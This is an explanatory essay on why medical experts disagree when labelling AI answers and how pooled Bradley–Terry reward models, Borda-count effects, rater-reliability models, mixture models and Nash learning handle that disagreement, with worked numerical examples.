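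The 0.27 is a kappa and the 0.84 is a correlation, so they can't be compared directly. If severity roughly followed a normal curve, a correlation of 0.84 would mean that two experts put about 82% of pairs in the same order, which is a kappa of about 0.63 for a balanced choice between two images. Experts would probably agree somewhat less often on single comparisons, because each expert's ranking combines many of them, but the improvement is still large.

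An invented example shows how classifications can conflict when the order doesn't. Two experts see six images, numbered from least to most severe.

| Image | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Normal |
| 2 | Pre-plus | Normal |
| 3 | Plus | Normal |
| 4 | Plus | Normal |
| 5 | Plus | Pre-plus |
| 6 | Plus | Plus |

The experts give the same diagnosis for only two images, and their weighted kappa is 0.18, but they never rank two images in opposite orders. If asked which of two images was worse, they could agree every time.

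These thresholds can also shift over time. A third paper, also called *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, compared experts' classifications in 2016 with those of a group about a decade earlier. The two groups ranked severity similarly (correlation 0.94), but the later group diagnosed plus and pre-plus disease at milder stages. A developer who combined classifications from both periods would see disagreement that pairwise comparisons would mostly avoid.

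The single-quality assumption works well here because doctors have one obvious thing to judge, which is how abnormal the vessels look. By contrast, one medical answer can be safer but less clear than another, or warmer but less urgent, and doctors must decide how much each difference counts. The images also covered a wide range of severity, which probably made agreement easier, as with the wireframes of buildings.

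A good ranking also doesn't settle what to do. Experts 1 and 2 agree that image 5 is worse than image 3, but Expert 1 might recommend treating both babies and Expert 2 neither. Comparisons remove the disagreement about thresholds from the data, but the doctors still have to resolve it to decide whom to treat.

### Ordinary diagnosis as a baseline

Doctors also disagree about patients, so we shouldn't attribute all their disagreement about AI answers to the unfamiliar task. Borgohain and Mariathas cite several examples. Pathologists' readings of breast biopsies agreed 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, an abnormality on the border between harmless and cancerous. Radiologists disagree in roughly 30–40% of cases in clinical trials. In field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, kappa was only 0.28 for major depression.

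Jafari and colleagues argue that if clinicians struggle to agree about people they can examine, we should expect even less agreement about an isolated piece of text. One reason to think so is that a psychiatrist can't ask a written prompt a follow-up question. But everyone who judges a text sees the same text. In the DSM-5 trials, two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately, and the patient could have told them different things, so it isn't obvious which task should produce more disagreement.

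When pathologists looked at the same atypia biopsy slides a second time, they repeated their original diagnosis only 53% of the time (95% confidence interval 47–59%). Borgohain and Mariathas suggest from this that occasion noise, the variation in one doctor's judgement from one occasion to another, might make up 20–40% of the HealthBench residual. This estimate is a guess, because atypia is unusually difficult to diagnose and the HealthBench physicians were grading text, not slides.

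### What could reduce the disagreement

The causes fall into four broad groups. The table shows how three common remedies would affect each one.

| Cause | More experts | More context in the prompt | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information: doctors imagine different patients | Average over more imagined patients | Removes much of it | Reveals the different assumptions but can't supply the facts |
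| Different thresholds: doctors agree which answer is safer but not whether it is safe enough | Average out individual strictness | Little effect | Shared examples can bring thresholds together |
| Different values: doctors weigh urgency and explanation differently | Measure the split more precisely without removing it | Helps only if doctors agree to follow the patient's wishes | May produce a joint label while the difference remains |
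| Error: a doctor overlooks a wrong dose | Average out independent errors but not shared ones | Little effect | Corrects the error if someone notices it |

Switching to comparisons is the simplest remedy for different thresholds. If a developer needs ratings, reference examples may help. *P Score* (2024) describes a set of nine photographs that doctors can use to grade the vessels in retinopathy of prematurity. A developer could similarly provide a few answers that illustrate each point on a safety scale.

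Better prompts may help more than Borgohain and Mariathas suggest. They emphasise that the kind of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians split, but statistics of this kind are usually small when the outcome is a single yes or no. If missing context causes the extra disagreement, and the rate of splits on prompts that lack context fell from 28.0% to 13.2%, the overall rate in this part of the dataset would fall from 19.2% to 13.3%. That would remove almost a third of the disagreements.

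Developers can't simply delete vague prompts, because real users write them, and a good answer may need to ask for the missing facts. They could instead tell all the experts to assume the same things about the patient. They could also let a doctor name a fact that her choice depends on, such as whether the father has fallen, and give her choice for each possibility.

### Should experts settle their differences?

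Some developers use adjudication, in which experts discuss a case they disagree about and agree on a label, or another expert decides. Jafari and colleagues doubt that this would have helped their psychiatrists, for three reasons:

- The psychiatrists had already spent 90 minutes aligning their ratings. Much longer discussions might make them conform to the group instead of giving their own professional judgement.
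- The interviews suggested that they disagreed because of their clinical outlooks, so one of them would have had to give up a defensible position.
- Adjudication assumes that there is a correct answer to find. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response."

These are good reasons not to force agreement, but they don't show that discussion would have been useless. The 90-minute session took place before the main ratings and used separate examples. The psychiatrists never went back over the answers they later disagreed about, so the study didn't test adjudication.

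Discussion might have been especially useful for the boundaries factor. The researchers could have asked the psychiatrists whether an answer must say that it comes from an AI. If the psychiatrists disagreed, the factor could have been split into two questions, whether the answer says it comes from an AI and whether it gives suitable advice about seeing a professional. All three might then have agreed on both questions while still disagreeing about how much the AI reminder mattered, and that disagreement would have been much smaller and easier to understand.

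Even without a blood test, some judgements can be checked against evidence. Agreement was also poor on correctness (ICC 0.204), which the rubric defined partly by clinical evidence and verifiable facts. If two psychiatrists disagree about whether a medicine is safe to stop suddenly, they can look it up. Borgohain and Mariathas cite earlier work on medical data by Schaekermann and colleagues, who used structured adjudication to distinguish disagreements that experts can resolve from those they can't.

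A developer can use discussion to learn why experts disagree without requiring them to agree. The doctors would first choose privately, then explain their choices to each other and choose again. If a doctor changes her mind because a colleague spotted a dangerous dose, her first choice was probably an error. If two doctors accept the same facts about the dizzy father and still prefer different answers, the developer could ask them again a few weeks later. A disagreement that remains after both steps is much better evidence of different standards than a single split vote.

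## What a pooled score does when experts hold different standards

Developers rarely collect evidence of that kind. The usual dataset doesn't even record who made each choice, so developers fit one pooled score to everybody's choices. Three invented examples show what such a score can hide.

### A divided panel and an undecided one

Suppose 60% of the doctors on a large panel put urgency first and pick answer X over answer Y nine times in ten. The other 40% put explanation first and pick Y nine times in ten. X's share of all the choices is:

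0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a score gap of log(0.58/0.42) = 0.32. On another panel, every doctor finds the answers nearly equal and picks X 58% of the time. The table compares the two panels.

| | Divided panel | Undecided panel |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that go to X | 58% | 58% |
| Fitted score gap | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Two random doctors agree | 51.3% | 51.3% |
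| The same doctor repeats her choice | 82% | 51.3% |

Collecting single votes from more doctors would only measure the 58% more precisely. Telling the panels apart requires the same doctor to judge the same comparison more than once. On the divided panel, a doctor repeats her choice in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases if she judges independently each time. The panels differ so much in how often doctors repeat their choices that asking 30 doctors to repeat the comparison would usually show which panel they came from.

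Each doctor on the divided panel follows the Bradley–Terry model, with a gap of 2.2 in one direction or the other. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes preference data the same way, with each person having their own scores and a randomly chosen person making each comparison.

A developer can also use different pairs, as long as the dataset records which doctor made each choice. Suppose two prompts about different patients both offer a choice between an urgent answer and a fuller one, and the panel splits in the same way on both. On the divided panel, 82% of doctors would favour the same type of answer both times. No doctor would judge the same text twice, so memory would be less of a problem.

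*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats training on human choices as a kind of voting, reports proofs that a developer with only one comparison per person can't tell an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. The proofs also show that two comparisons per person can be enough to work out the mix of preferences, but only under assumptions about how those preferences depend on features of the answers.

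Repeated comparisons don't show why a doctor is consistent. She may value urgency, or she may picture a father who lives alone every time she reads the prompt.

### Consistent doctors with an inconsistent majority

Suppose a panel of doctors contains three equal groups. One ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Two-thirds of the doctors prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a circle, called a Condorcet cycle, even though each doctor's ranking is consistent.

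If the developer compares all pairs equally often, each answer wins half of its comparisons and all three get the same score. The model then predicts an even split on every pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same percentages to show why no scores can fit. To predict a two-thirds majority, the model needs a gap of log 2, or 0.69, between the two answers' scores. The three gaps around the circle would add up to 2.08, but score differences around a circle always add up to zero.

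A developer could easily miss this. The average loss would be 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicted the true percentages. Testing individual doctors for cycles would reveal nothing. But if a different doctor judged each pair, about 30% of trios would contain the majority's cycle and 4% would contain the reverse one, an imbalance that random error can't produce.

The tie also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If nobody compares C with A, the fitted scores put A first and C last, and they imply that 80% of doctors prefer A to C, when only a third do.

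Dong and colleagues add that a reward model can avoid some cycles if it doesn't distinguish between certain answers. If it can't distinguish A from C, it has to give them the same score, which loses a real difference but leaves fewer preferences to reconcile. They tested this on people's preferences among jokes, kinds of sushi and chatbot replies. As they let the model distinguish more items, it lost less information, but there were more preferences that no single score could fit.

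They report that the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. That probably reflects how they fitted the scores, because a model that can distinguish more answers can also be fitted without using the extra detail, so its best possible fit can't be worse. Their results are weak evidence for using a cruder model, but better evidence that a more capable one won't remove the conflict.

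### How a weaker answer can change the winner

In the last example, answer A tells the family to ring the prescriber today, answer B explains the problem at length, and answer C is B with a useful paragraph missing. The 55% of doctors who put urgency first rank the answers A, B, C, while the 45% who put explanation first rank them B, C, A. The table shows the Bradley–Terry fit when the developer compares all pairs equally often.

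| Pair | Doctors who prefer the first answer | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The scores are 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C. B scores highest although most doctors prefer A to B. If the developer removes C, A scores 0.20 more than B. No doctor ranks C first, but including it raises B's score relative to A's because B beats C every time, while A beats C only 55% of the time.

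### Training as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that this is a general rule by proving that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. In this voting method, each voter choosing among three candidates gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. If 100 doctors voted on the answers above, B would get 145 points, A 110 and C 45.

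Fitting the Bradley–Terry model makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. If all the answers face the same opponents equally often, a higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most actual wins has the highest score. This is true even if the doctors hold different standards and their pooled choices don't follow the model.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate score for each answer that training can set freely. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores so that a solution always exists, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof without the penalty. The mathematics is much older than RLHF, and Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to Zermelo.

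The option with the highest Borda count isn't always the one with the highest average value. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option b has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the others, and everyone values option c at 2. Option a has the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to each alternative. Option b still gets the highest Borda count, because 90% of people prefer it to c.

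They also prove that pooled scores rank the options by average value if people's valuations vary around each option's average independently and in the same way for every option. Occasion noise might roughly meet this condition, but a lasting split between experts who favour urgency and experts who favour explanation does not.

### How far the Borda result applies

Developers usually sample answers from a language model rather than choosing them uniformly at random, and the model may write many versions of the same reply. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem for this case, in which common answers count more as opponents.

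We can apply it to the 55–45 panel. A's win rate is 5 percentage points higher than B's when the opponent is A or B, counting an answer against itself as a tie, and 45 points lower when the opponent is C. These differences cancel out when C makes up 10% of the sampled answers. A scores highest if C's share is smaller than that, and B does if it is larger. How often a language model generates slightly worse versions of B could therefore determine which answer the reward model scores highest.

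Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Someone then has to decide how to measure closeness. Two answers that differ only in a dose are nearly identical as text, but a doctor would not treat them as copies.

A reward model also computes scores from features of the text, so it can't set each score freely. As a result, it can score one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first, which the Borda count never does. For example, suppose a very simple reward model scores answers only by length. If doctors usually prefer shorter answers, it would give an answer a lower score after someone added an essential warning, even if every doctor wanted the warning there. A large network should avoid a mistake this simple, but Halpern and colleagues report that the problem extends beyond simple linear models.

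Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 reply by Xiao and colleagues, who prove that RLHF does respect the majority on each pair if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But that majority is then only one person, so the proof seems to offer little reassurance about what a wider panel would prefer.

Another objection is that an election has a fixed list of candidates. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Dai and Fleisig with pointing out that a language model can write endless variations, and that the model changes as developers collect data. Most prompts in a reward-model dataset also have only two answers, and with two candidates the Borda count is a majority vote. The reversal between A and B could still happen across prompts. If some prompts pair urgent answers with full explanations, and others pair either type with incomplete explanations, the network may learn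 one score for each type from all the prompts together.

### What reward models do with contested pairs

In theory, a reward model trained on enough individual votes gives two responses similar scores when the votes between them are split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that real reward models often give such responses very different scores.

The researchers used two datasets of general chatbot conversations. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences from the ratings. After excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that people disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

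The table shows results for a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings. The gap is the average difference between its predicted ratings for the two answers.

| How people judged the pair | Predicted gap |
|---|---|
| Agreed that one answer was better | 1.57 |
| Strong preferences in both directions | 1.34 |
| All contested pairs | 1.22 |
| Agreed that it was a tie | 0.86 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models treat contested pairs much like pairs people agree on. For this model, contested pairs as a whole fall halfway between pairs with an agreed preference and pairs agreed to be ties. Their conclusion fits this model better on pairs where people strongly preferred opposite sides, which is where it matters most.

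They also tested whether a small gap identifies strongly contested pairs. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair from the comparison group, so guessing gives 0.5. Their Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. If the comparison group included agreed ties, that would lower the scores, because ties should have small gaps too. But it would also illustrate the main difficulty, that a small gap can mean either indifference or conflict.

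Majority labels explain part of the result, since a three-to-one vote becomes the same label as a unanimous one. But training on every vote in MultiPref reduced the average predicted probability for agreed preferences from 79% to 67%. The models also became no better at finding contested pairs, probably because the network learns features that win on average. If detailed answers usually win, it will give a detailed answer a high score even on a prompt where people disagree about how much detail they want.

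Language models that act as judges have a similar problem. On MultiPref, one such model picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed on a preference (73.1%).

Zhang and colleagues say that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than simple noise. In the samples they examined, length contributed to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. But the researchers inferred these causes by reading the answers, and without repeat judgements they couldn't check whether someone who prefers a short answer today would still prefer it next week. The annotators also weren't chosen as medical experts, and a similar study of doctors' comparisons is hard to find.

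Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a sharper conflict by training reward models on comparisons labelled for helpfulness, for harmlessness, or for a mixture of the two. They then evaluated the models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

| Training labels | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
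| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but lost much of the protection against harm. However, the researchers got this result only after making it harder to predict which standard a label followed. In the original data, harmful requests mostly came with harmlessness labels, so a model could infer the standard from the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

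If psychiatrists label the mental health prompts and cardiologists label the heart prompts, one reward model can learn a different standard for each subject. But it can't learn a separate standard for each of two psychiatrists who label the same kind of prompt.

### How a minority standard disappears

Reinforcement learning can make a language model give a narrowly preferred answer almost every time. Suppose X and Y start out equally likely, and the developer uses the formula given earlier with a penalty strength β of 0.1. A gap of 0.32 then makes X about 25 times as likely as Y, so the model gives X in 96% of cases. Hardly any doctor on the undecided panel would mind, but 40% of the doctors on the divided panel would see the model almost always give an answer that they reject nine times in ten.

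With no penalty, the model would give only the highest-scoring answer. Raheja and Pochhi call this preference collapse, and cite work finding that it particularly affects groups underrepresented in the data.

The minority may also have more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but a poorer student may never learn how to pay for college. Similarly, a medical chatbot might learn to omit a warning that matters only to patients with kidney disease, if most doctors on the panel rarely treat such patients.

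### Who decides the mix

On a panel of five doctors, three who put urgency first and two who put explanation first produce the gap of 0.32 in favour of X. If the developer replaces one urgency-first doctor with an explanation-first one, the gap becomes 0.32 in favour of Y. The choice of doctors determines how the language model answers, even if the developer hired whoever was available.

The pooled score depends on how many labels each doctor supplies, as well as how many doctors hold each standard. If the three urgency-first doctors each label 100 pairs and the two explanation-first doctors each label 200, the explanation-first doctors supply 57% of the data. Y then wins about 56% of the choices, although most of the panel prefers X. An uneven split of the labelling could have a similar effect with three psychiatrists who emphasise safety, engagement and cultural context, as in the study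 by Jafari and colleagues.

Developers must also choose how to combine the votes. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label. Training then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. Another method, a maximal lottery, picks an answer at random, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative would beat the lottery by majority on average. The table applies these rules to the two panels with three answers.

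| Rule | Panel with a cycle | 55–45 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled scores, all pairs equally common | Three-way tie | B wins |
| Majority label for each pair | Three-way tie | A wins |
| Maximal lottery | Each answer a third of the time | A every time |

The doctors' opinions are the same in every row. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a collective decision rule of this kind, so no method is neutral.

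Experts who understood the rule could also exploit it. On the 55–45 panel, the urgency-first doctors could falsely claim to prefer C to B. A would then win with 110 points, against 100 for C and 90 for B. Doctors who label anonymous pairs for an hourly fee have little reason to do this, but a professional body that helped to design a medical chatbot might have more.

### Why a developer might still pool

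A language model has to give some answer to the woman whose father is dizzy, so there must be a rule for settling the doctors' disagreement. Using one doctor's standard would be a policy choice too, and it would include that doctor's mistakes. Pooling is most useful when doctors disagree because some of them have made a mistake. If a fifth of doctors overlook a dangerous dose, the other four-fifths will outvote them.

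Pooling can also produce a reasonable compromise. Every doctor on the 55–45 panel ranks B first or second, while 45% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers with broad acceptance over ones that a narrower majority prefers, so B's win may be a good outcome. They also mention the standard criticism that bland options can beat distinctive ones. In medicine, advice to "consult a professional" might do well simply because few doctors object to it.

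Jafari and colleagues are more critical. They call aggregated expert labels "arithmetic compromises" that erase the experts' professional philosophies. But aggregation can fail to produce even a compromise, as on the divided panel, where one side gets its preferred answer nearly every time.

A ranking also doesn't show whether the compromise is acceptable. The urgency-first doctors may think B is nearly as good as A, or they may think B is dangerous and C is worse. A developer could find out by asking each doctor whether an answer is safe enough to send, as well as which one is better. Storing each doctor's identity with her choices would also let the developer refit the scores with different weights for the two camps and see which answers change places.

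## Models that represent several experts or several qualities

When a dataset records who made each choice, a developer can fit models that go beyond a single pooled score. Some add only one or two parameters per expert. Others have separate scores for groups of experts or for different criteria, and the most flexible have no single score for each answer.

### A reliability number for each expert

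Some paid annotators choose at random. If a fifth of the choices on a pair are random and the other annotators pick answer A 90% of the time, A's share falls to 82%, and the fitted gap between the two answers shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5 in log-odds.

Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013, corrects for this by giving each rater a reliability η between 0 and 1, as *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, then:

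P(rater picks A) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

A rater with an η of 1 follows the shared scores, one with 0.5 picks at random, and one with 0 tends to pick the worse answer. Other models, which *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses for comparison, multiply the gap between two answers' scores by a number for each rater. If that number is small, the model treats the rater's choices as nearly random, so they have little effect on the estimated scores.

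These models need rater identifiers and enough comparisons from each rater to estimate that rater's reliability. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* cites Chen and colleagues' finding that the plain Bradley–Terry model performs badly on crowdsourced data when some raters are more reliable than others.

Models that estimate each rater's reliability, such as Crowd-BT, still assume one true score per answer, so they treat a doctor with a different standard as an unreliable judge. On the divided panel, 60% of doctors pick X nine times in ten and 40% pick Y nine times in ten. If the same split recurs across many prompts, Crowd-BT can fit it perfectly by giving the majority an η of 1 and the minority an η of 0. It then counts the minority's votes for Y as evidence for X, and X's lead grows from 0.32 to 2.2. The model would fit equally well with all the scores and reliabilities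 reversed, so the developer has to assume that most raters are reliable.

A doctor who dissents only occasionally also loses influence. Suppose she agrees with the majority's view on 80% of pairs and disagrees on the 20% that set urgency against explanation. If every doctor follows her own view nine times in ten, Crowd-BT gives her an η of about 0.8. The model then gives less weight to all her judgements, including those about wrong doses, which she spots as well as anyone.

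*Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) combines reliability estimates with a limited labelling budget. If a developer used such estimates to decide which doctors to keep hiring, the dissenters could disappear from the data.

### A personal scale for each expert

Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, assume instead that most differences between experts are legitimate. Their dataset, MENTAT, covers everyday decisions in psychiatry and includes 57 questions about triage and documentation that have several plausible answers. Eight experts rated each question's five possible answers from 0 to 100, with about 11.5 sets of ratings per question. The researchers then turned every pair of unequal ratings into a comparison, so no expert directly chose between two answers.

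They fitted a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model, which has shared scores β and two extra numbers for each expert a:

P(expert a prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(γₐ + αₐ(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

The slope α describes how sharply an expert separates the answers. With a score gap of 1 and no offset, an expert with a slope of 0.5 picks the better answer 62% of the time, and one with a slope of 2 picks it 88% of the time. The model penalises slopes far from 1 and offsets (γ) far from 0. This is a form of partial pooling, in which each expert's estimate is a compromise between her own data and a common value.

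This model always ranked the question author's preferred answer in the top three, while the plain model ranked it last on at least one question. Lamparth and colleagues admit that this metric isn't ideal, and just a few questions could account for the difference.

The offset is hard to interpret. If answers i and j have equal scores and an expert's offset is 0.5, the model gives a 62% chance that she prefers i to j. With the labels swapped, it also gives a 62% chance that she prefers j to i. Both can be true only if the order of the answers matters, for instance because she favours whichever comes first.

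The slopes can't represent a pattern difference either. Lamparth and colleagues restrict them to values between 0.5 and 2, so apart from the offset, the model gives every expert the same ranking of the answers. The final preference labels use only the shared scores. The model therefore smooths out differences between experts, even though its designers consider most of those differences legitimate.

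Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies partial pooling after a reward model has been trained. He predicts each person's rating of an answer as a slope times the reward model's score, plus an offset. Each person's slope and offset are a weighted average:

estimate = ω × own value + (1 − ω) × average value for all raters

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

τ² is the variance of the true values across raters, and V is the uncertainty in one rater's own value, also expressed as a variance. If raters truly differ a lot, or this rater has supplied plenty of data, ω is close to 1 and her own value dominates.

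Suppose doctors' true offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points, so τ² is 100. The random error in a single rating has a standard deviation of 20 points, so V is 400 divided by the number of ratings. One doctor's ratings average 20 points below what the common scale predicts.

| Her ratings so far | V | Weight ω | Estimated offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.2 | −4 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.5 | −10 |
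| 16 | 25 | 0.8 | −16 |
| 36 | 11 | 0.9 | −18 |

A rater may give one low rating because she is strict or just because the answer struck her badly, but if she gives 36, strictness explains them much better.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 people's ratings in PRISM. The typical prediction error fell from 25.52 to 23.33 points on a 100-point scale, a reduction of 8.58% compared with using one scale for everyone. But correcting only the offsets, or how high each person rates overall, reduced the error by 7.46%, so most of the improvement came from differences that already cancel out when one person compares two answers. On MultiPref, which contains ordered preferences, the improvement was only 0.47%.

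The method also left accuracy on pairs unchanged at 68.34%, because multiplying two scores by the same positive slope and adding the same offset never changes which is higher.

Shrinkage made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. It did worse than the common scale with about three ratings per person, and better with five or more. It moves estimates closest to the average for people who have supplied little data, so a doctor with unusual standards who labels only a few answers will look nearly average.

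A model can represent a pattern difference only if an expert's personal term depends on the answer. A developer could give each doctor her own weights for features such as urgency and detail and use the same formula to pull each weight towards the panel's average.

### Groups of experts with different scores

A mixture model assumes that the panel contains several groups, each with its own scores:

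P(A preferred to B) = Σ (share of group k) × (chance that group k prefers A to B)

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proposes EM-DPO, which finds such groups and trains a separate language model for each. The method alternates between estimating which group each person belongs to and retraining the models.

On the divided panel, the method might start from a belief that 60% of doctors put urgency first. If a doctor picks the fuller answer, the chance that she belongs to the urgency group falls to:

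(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 14%

After a second choice of the same kind, it falls to 2%. Training then counts her choices almost entirely towards the other group's model. Crowd-BT would have treated the same choices as mistakes.

Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that choices between two answers can't always reveal the groups, no matter how many people take part. If two equal groups weigh the features of an answer in exactly opposite ways, the choices for every pair split 50–50, just as they would if nobody had a preference.

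Asking people to pick a favourite from three answers can distinguish a divided group from one with no preferences, even when every pair splits evenly. For example, doctors might compare an urgent answer, a balanced one and a full explanation. Half of them prefer urgent to balanced nine times in ten, and balanced to full nine times in ten. The other half have the reverse preferences. All three pairs split evenly, but if each doctor chooses among all three answers under the same model, only about 10% pick the balanced one and 45% pick each of the others. If nobody had a preference, each answer would get a third.

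The proof that three-way choices are enough comes from econometrics. It assumes an unlimited number of people, sufficiently varied answers, and scores that are weighted sums of known features, but it requires only one choice per person and no rater identifiers. Chidambaram and colleagues report that three-way choices also performed better than two-way choices in their experiments.

They call binary comparisons fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse preferences, however large the dataset. That is too strong when a developer can link several choices to the same person. In the example, a doctor who prefers urgent to balanced will usually prefer balanced to full, and linking her two choices would show this. EM-DPO itself uses such links to estimate which group someone belongs to.

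The method also assumes that each group is equally likely to see each prompt. This assumption fails if specialists label only prompts from their own field, and a difference between fields could then look like a difference between doctors. The developer must choose the number of groups. With three psychiatrists, the method could easily put each one in a separate group.

### A range of scores for each answer

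Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, gives each answer a mean score μ and a spread σ. One version uses the normal curve:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The formula is Thurstone's law with uncorrelated impressions, except that a neural network predicts the mean and spread from the text.

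A developer can use the spread to avoid contested answers. Suppose one answer has a mean of 7 and a spread of 3, while another has a mean of 6.5 and a spread of 0.5. If the developer subtracts the spread from the mean, the first answer scores 4 and the second scores 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that this kind of caution made a model trained on mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels less likely to favour harmful replies to jailbreaks.

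The model can learn from ordinary comparisons without rater identifiers, but those comparisons give little information about the spread. If 58% of doctors prefer X to Y, the means could differ by 0.29 if each answer has a spread of 1, or by 2.9 if each has a spread of 10. The network has to infer the spread from how similar answers fared in other pairs.

Even a well-estimated spread doesn't show whether doctors hold different standards or just find the answer hard to judge.

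### A score for each criterion

Instead of separating the experts, a developer can separate the qualities they care about:

total score = w₁ × safety + w₂ × explanation + …

This needs ratings or comparisons on each criterion, like those clinicians gave on MOOVE. The developer then sets each criterion's weight openly. In the table, two doctors agree on every rating for the answers to the woman with the dizzy father.

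| | Safety | Explanation | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Answer 2 | 7 | 8 | 7.3 | 7.5 |

Answer 1 wins whenever safety gets more than 60% of the weight. A doctor who favours urgency and one who favours explanation can disagree about how much weight safety should get while agreeing that answer 1 is safer.

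A weighted total also lets a very good explanation make up for poor safety. A developer who doesn't want this can reject any answer below a minimum safety score before comparing totals. Unlike Tversky's rule about small differences, a fixed minimum can't create a cycle.

Chidambaram and colleagues point out that ratings on several criteria cost more to collect than a single choice, and that the developer must choose the criteria before collecting the data. Those criteria may leave out something a doctor cares about.

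Scoring criteria separately also doesn't guarantee that experts judge them separately. In Jafari and colleagues' study of three psychiatrists, ratings for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, so collecting both added little. The average of the three psychiatrists' ratings had a reliability of 0.556 for active listening but only 0.223 for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues recommend checking each criterion's reliability before deciding whether to average its ratings. If psychiatrists mean different things by "boundaries", a separate score for it still assumes a single quality, but within that criterion rather than across the whole answer.

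### Models that allow cycles

All the models so far give each answer at least one score on a common scale. To represent a cycle directly, a model can instead look at both answers together. The general preference model does this by giving each answer several coordinates. With two coordinates per answer, a simple version is:

log-odds that A beats B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping the answers reverses the sign, so the two probabilities add up to 100%. If we place three answers at equal distances around a circle of the right size, each beats the next two-thirds of the time. This reproduces the panel with the Condorcet cycle, which we cannot do by giving each answer a single score.

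The data need to include all three pairs from at least some trios of answers, with enough judgements to tell a real cycle from random error. Otherwise the extra coordinates may just fit noise.

Without a single ranking, the developer also needs a different training goal. Raheja and Pochhi describe Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two language models. The goal is a model whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons with any other model's answers. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves more generally that optimal behaviour can exist for preferences that no reward function represents.

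For the panel with the cycle, Nash learning produces a model that gives each answer a third of the time, as a maximal lottery would. This is fair to the three groups of doctors, but two families with the same question could receive different advice by chance.

Nash learning doesn't protect a minority when there is no cycle. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the solution for the divided panel is to give X every time, as it is with a pooled score.

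### Asking experts to declare their framework

Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their clinical framework before labelling. One psychiatrist might prioritise immediate safety, for example, and another keeping the user engaged. The dataset would store the framework with each label, so a reward model could learn to score each answer under each framework.

This approach resembles a mixture model in which the experts name their own groups. The names make the groups easier to discuss than groups an algorithm finds. The developer also looks for different standards from the start, instead of discovering them in interviews afterwards.

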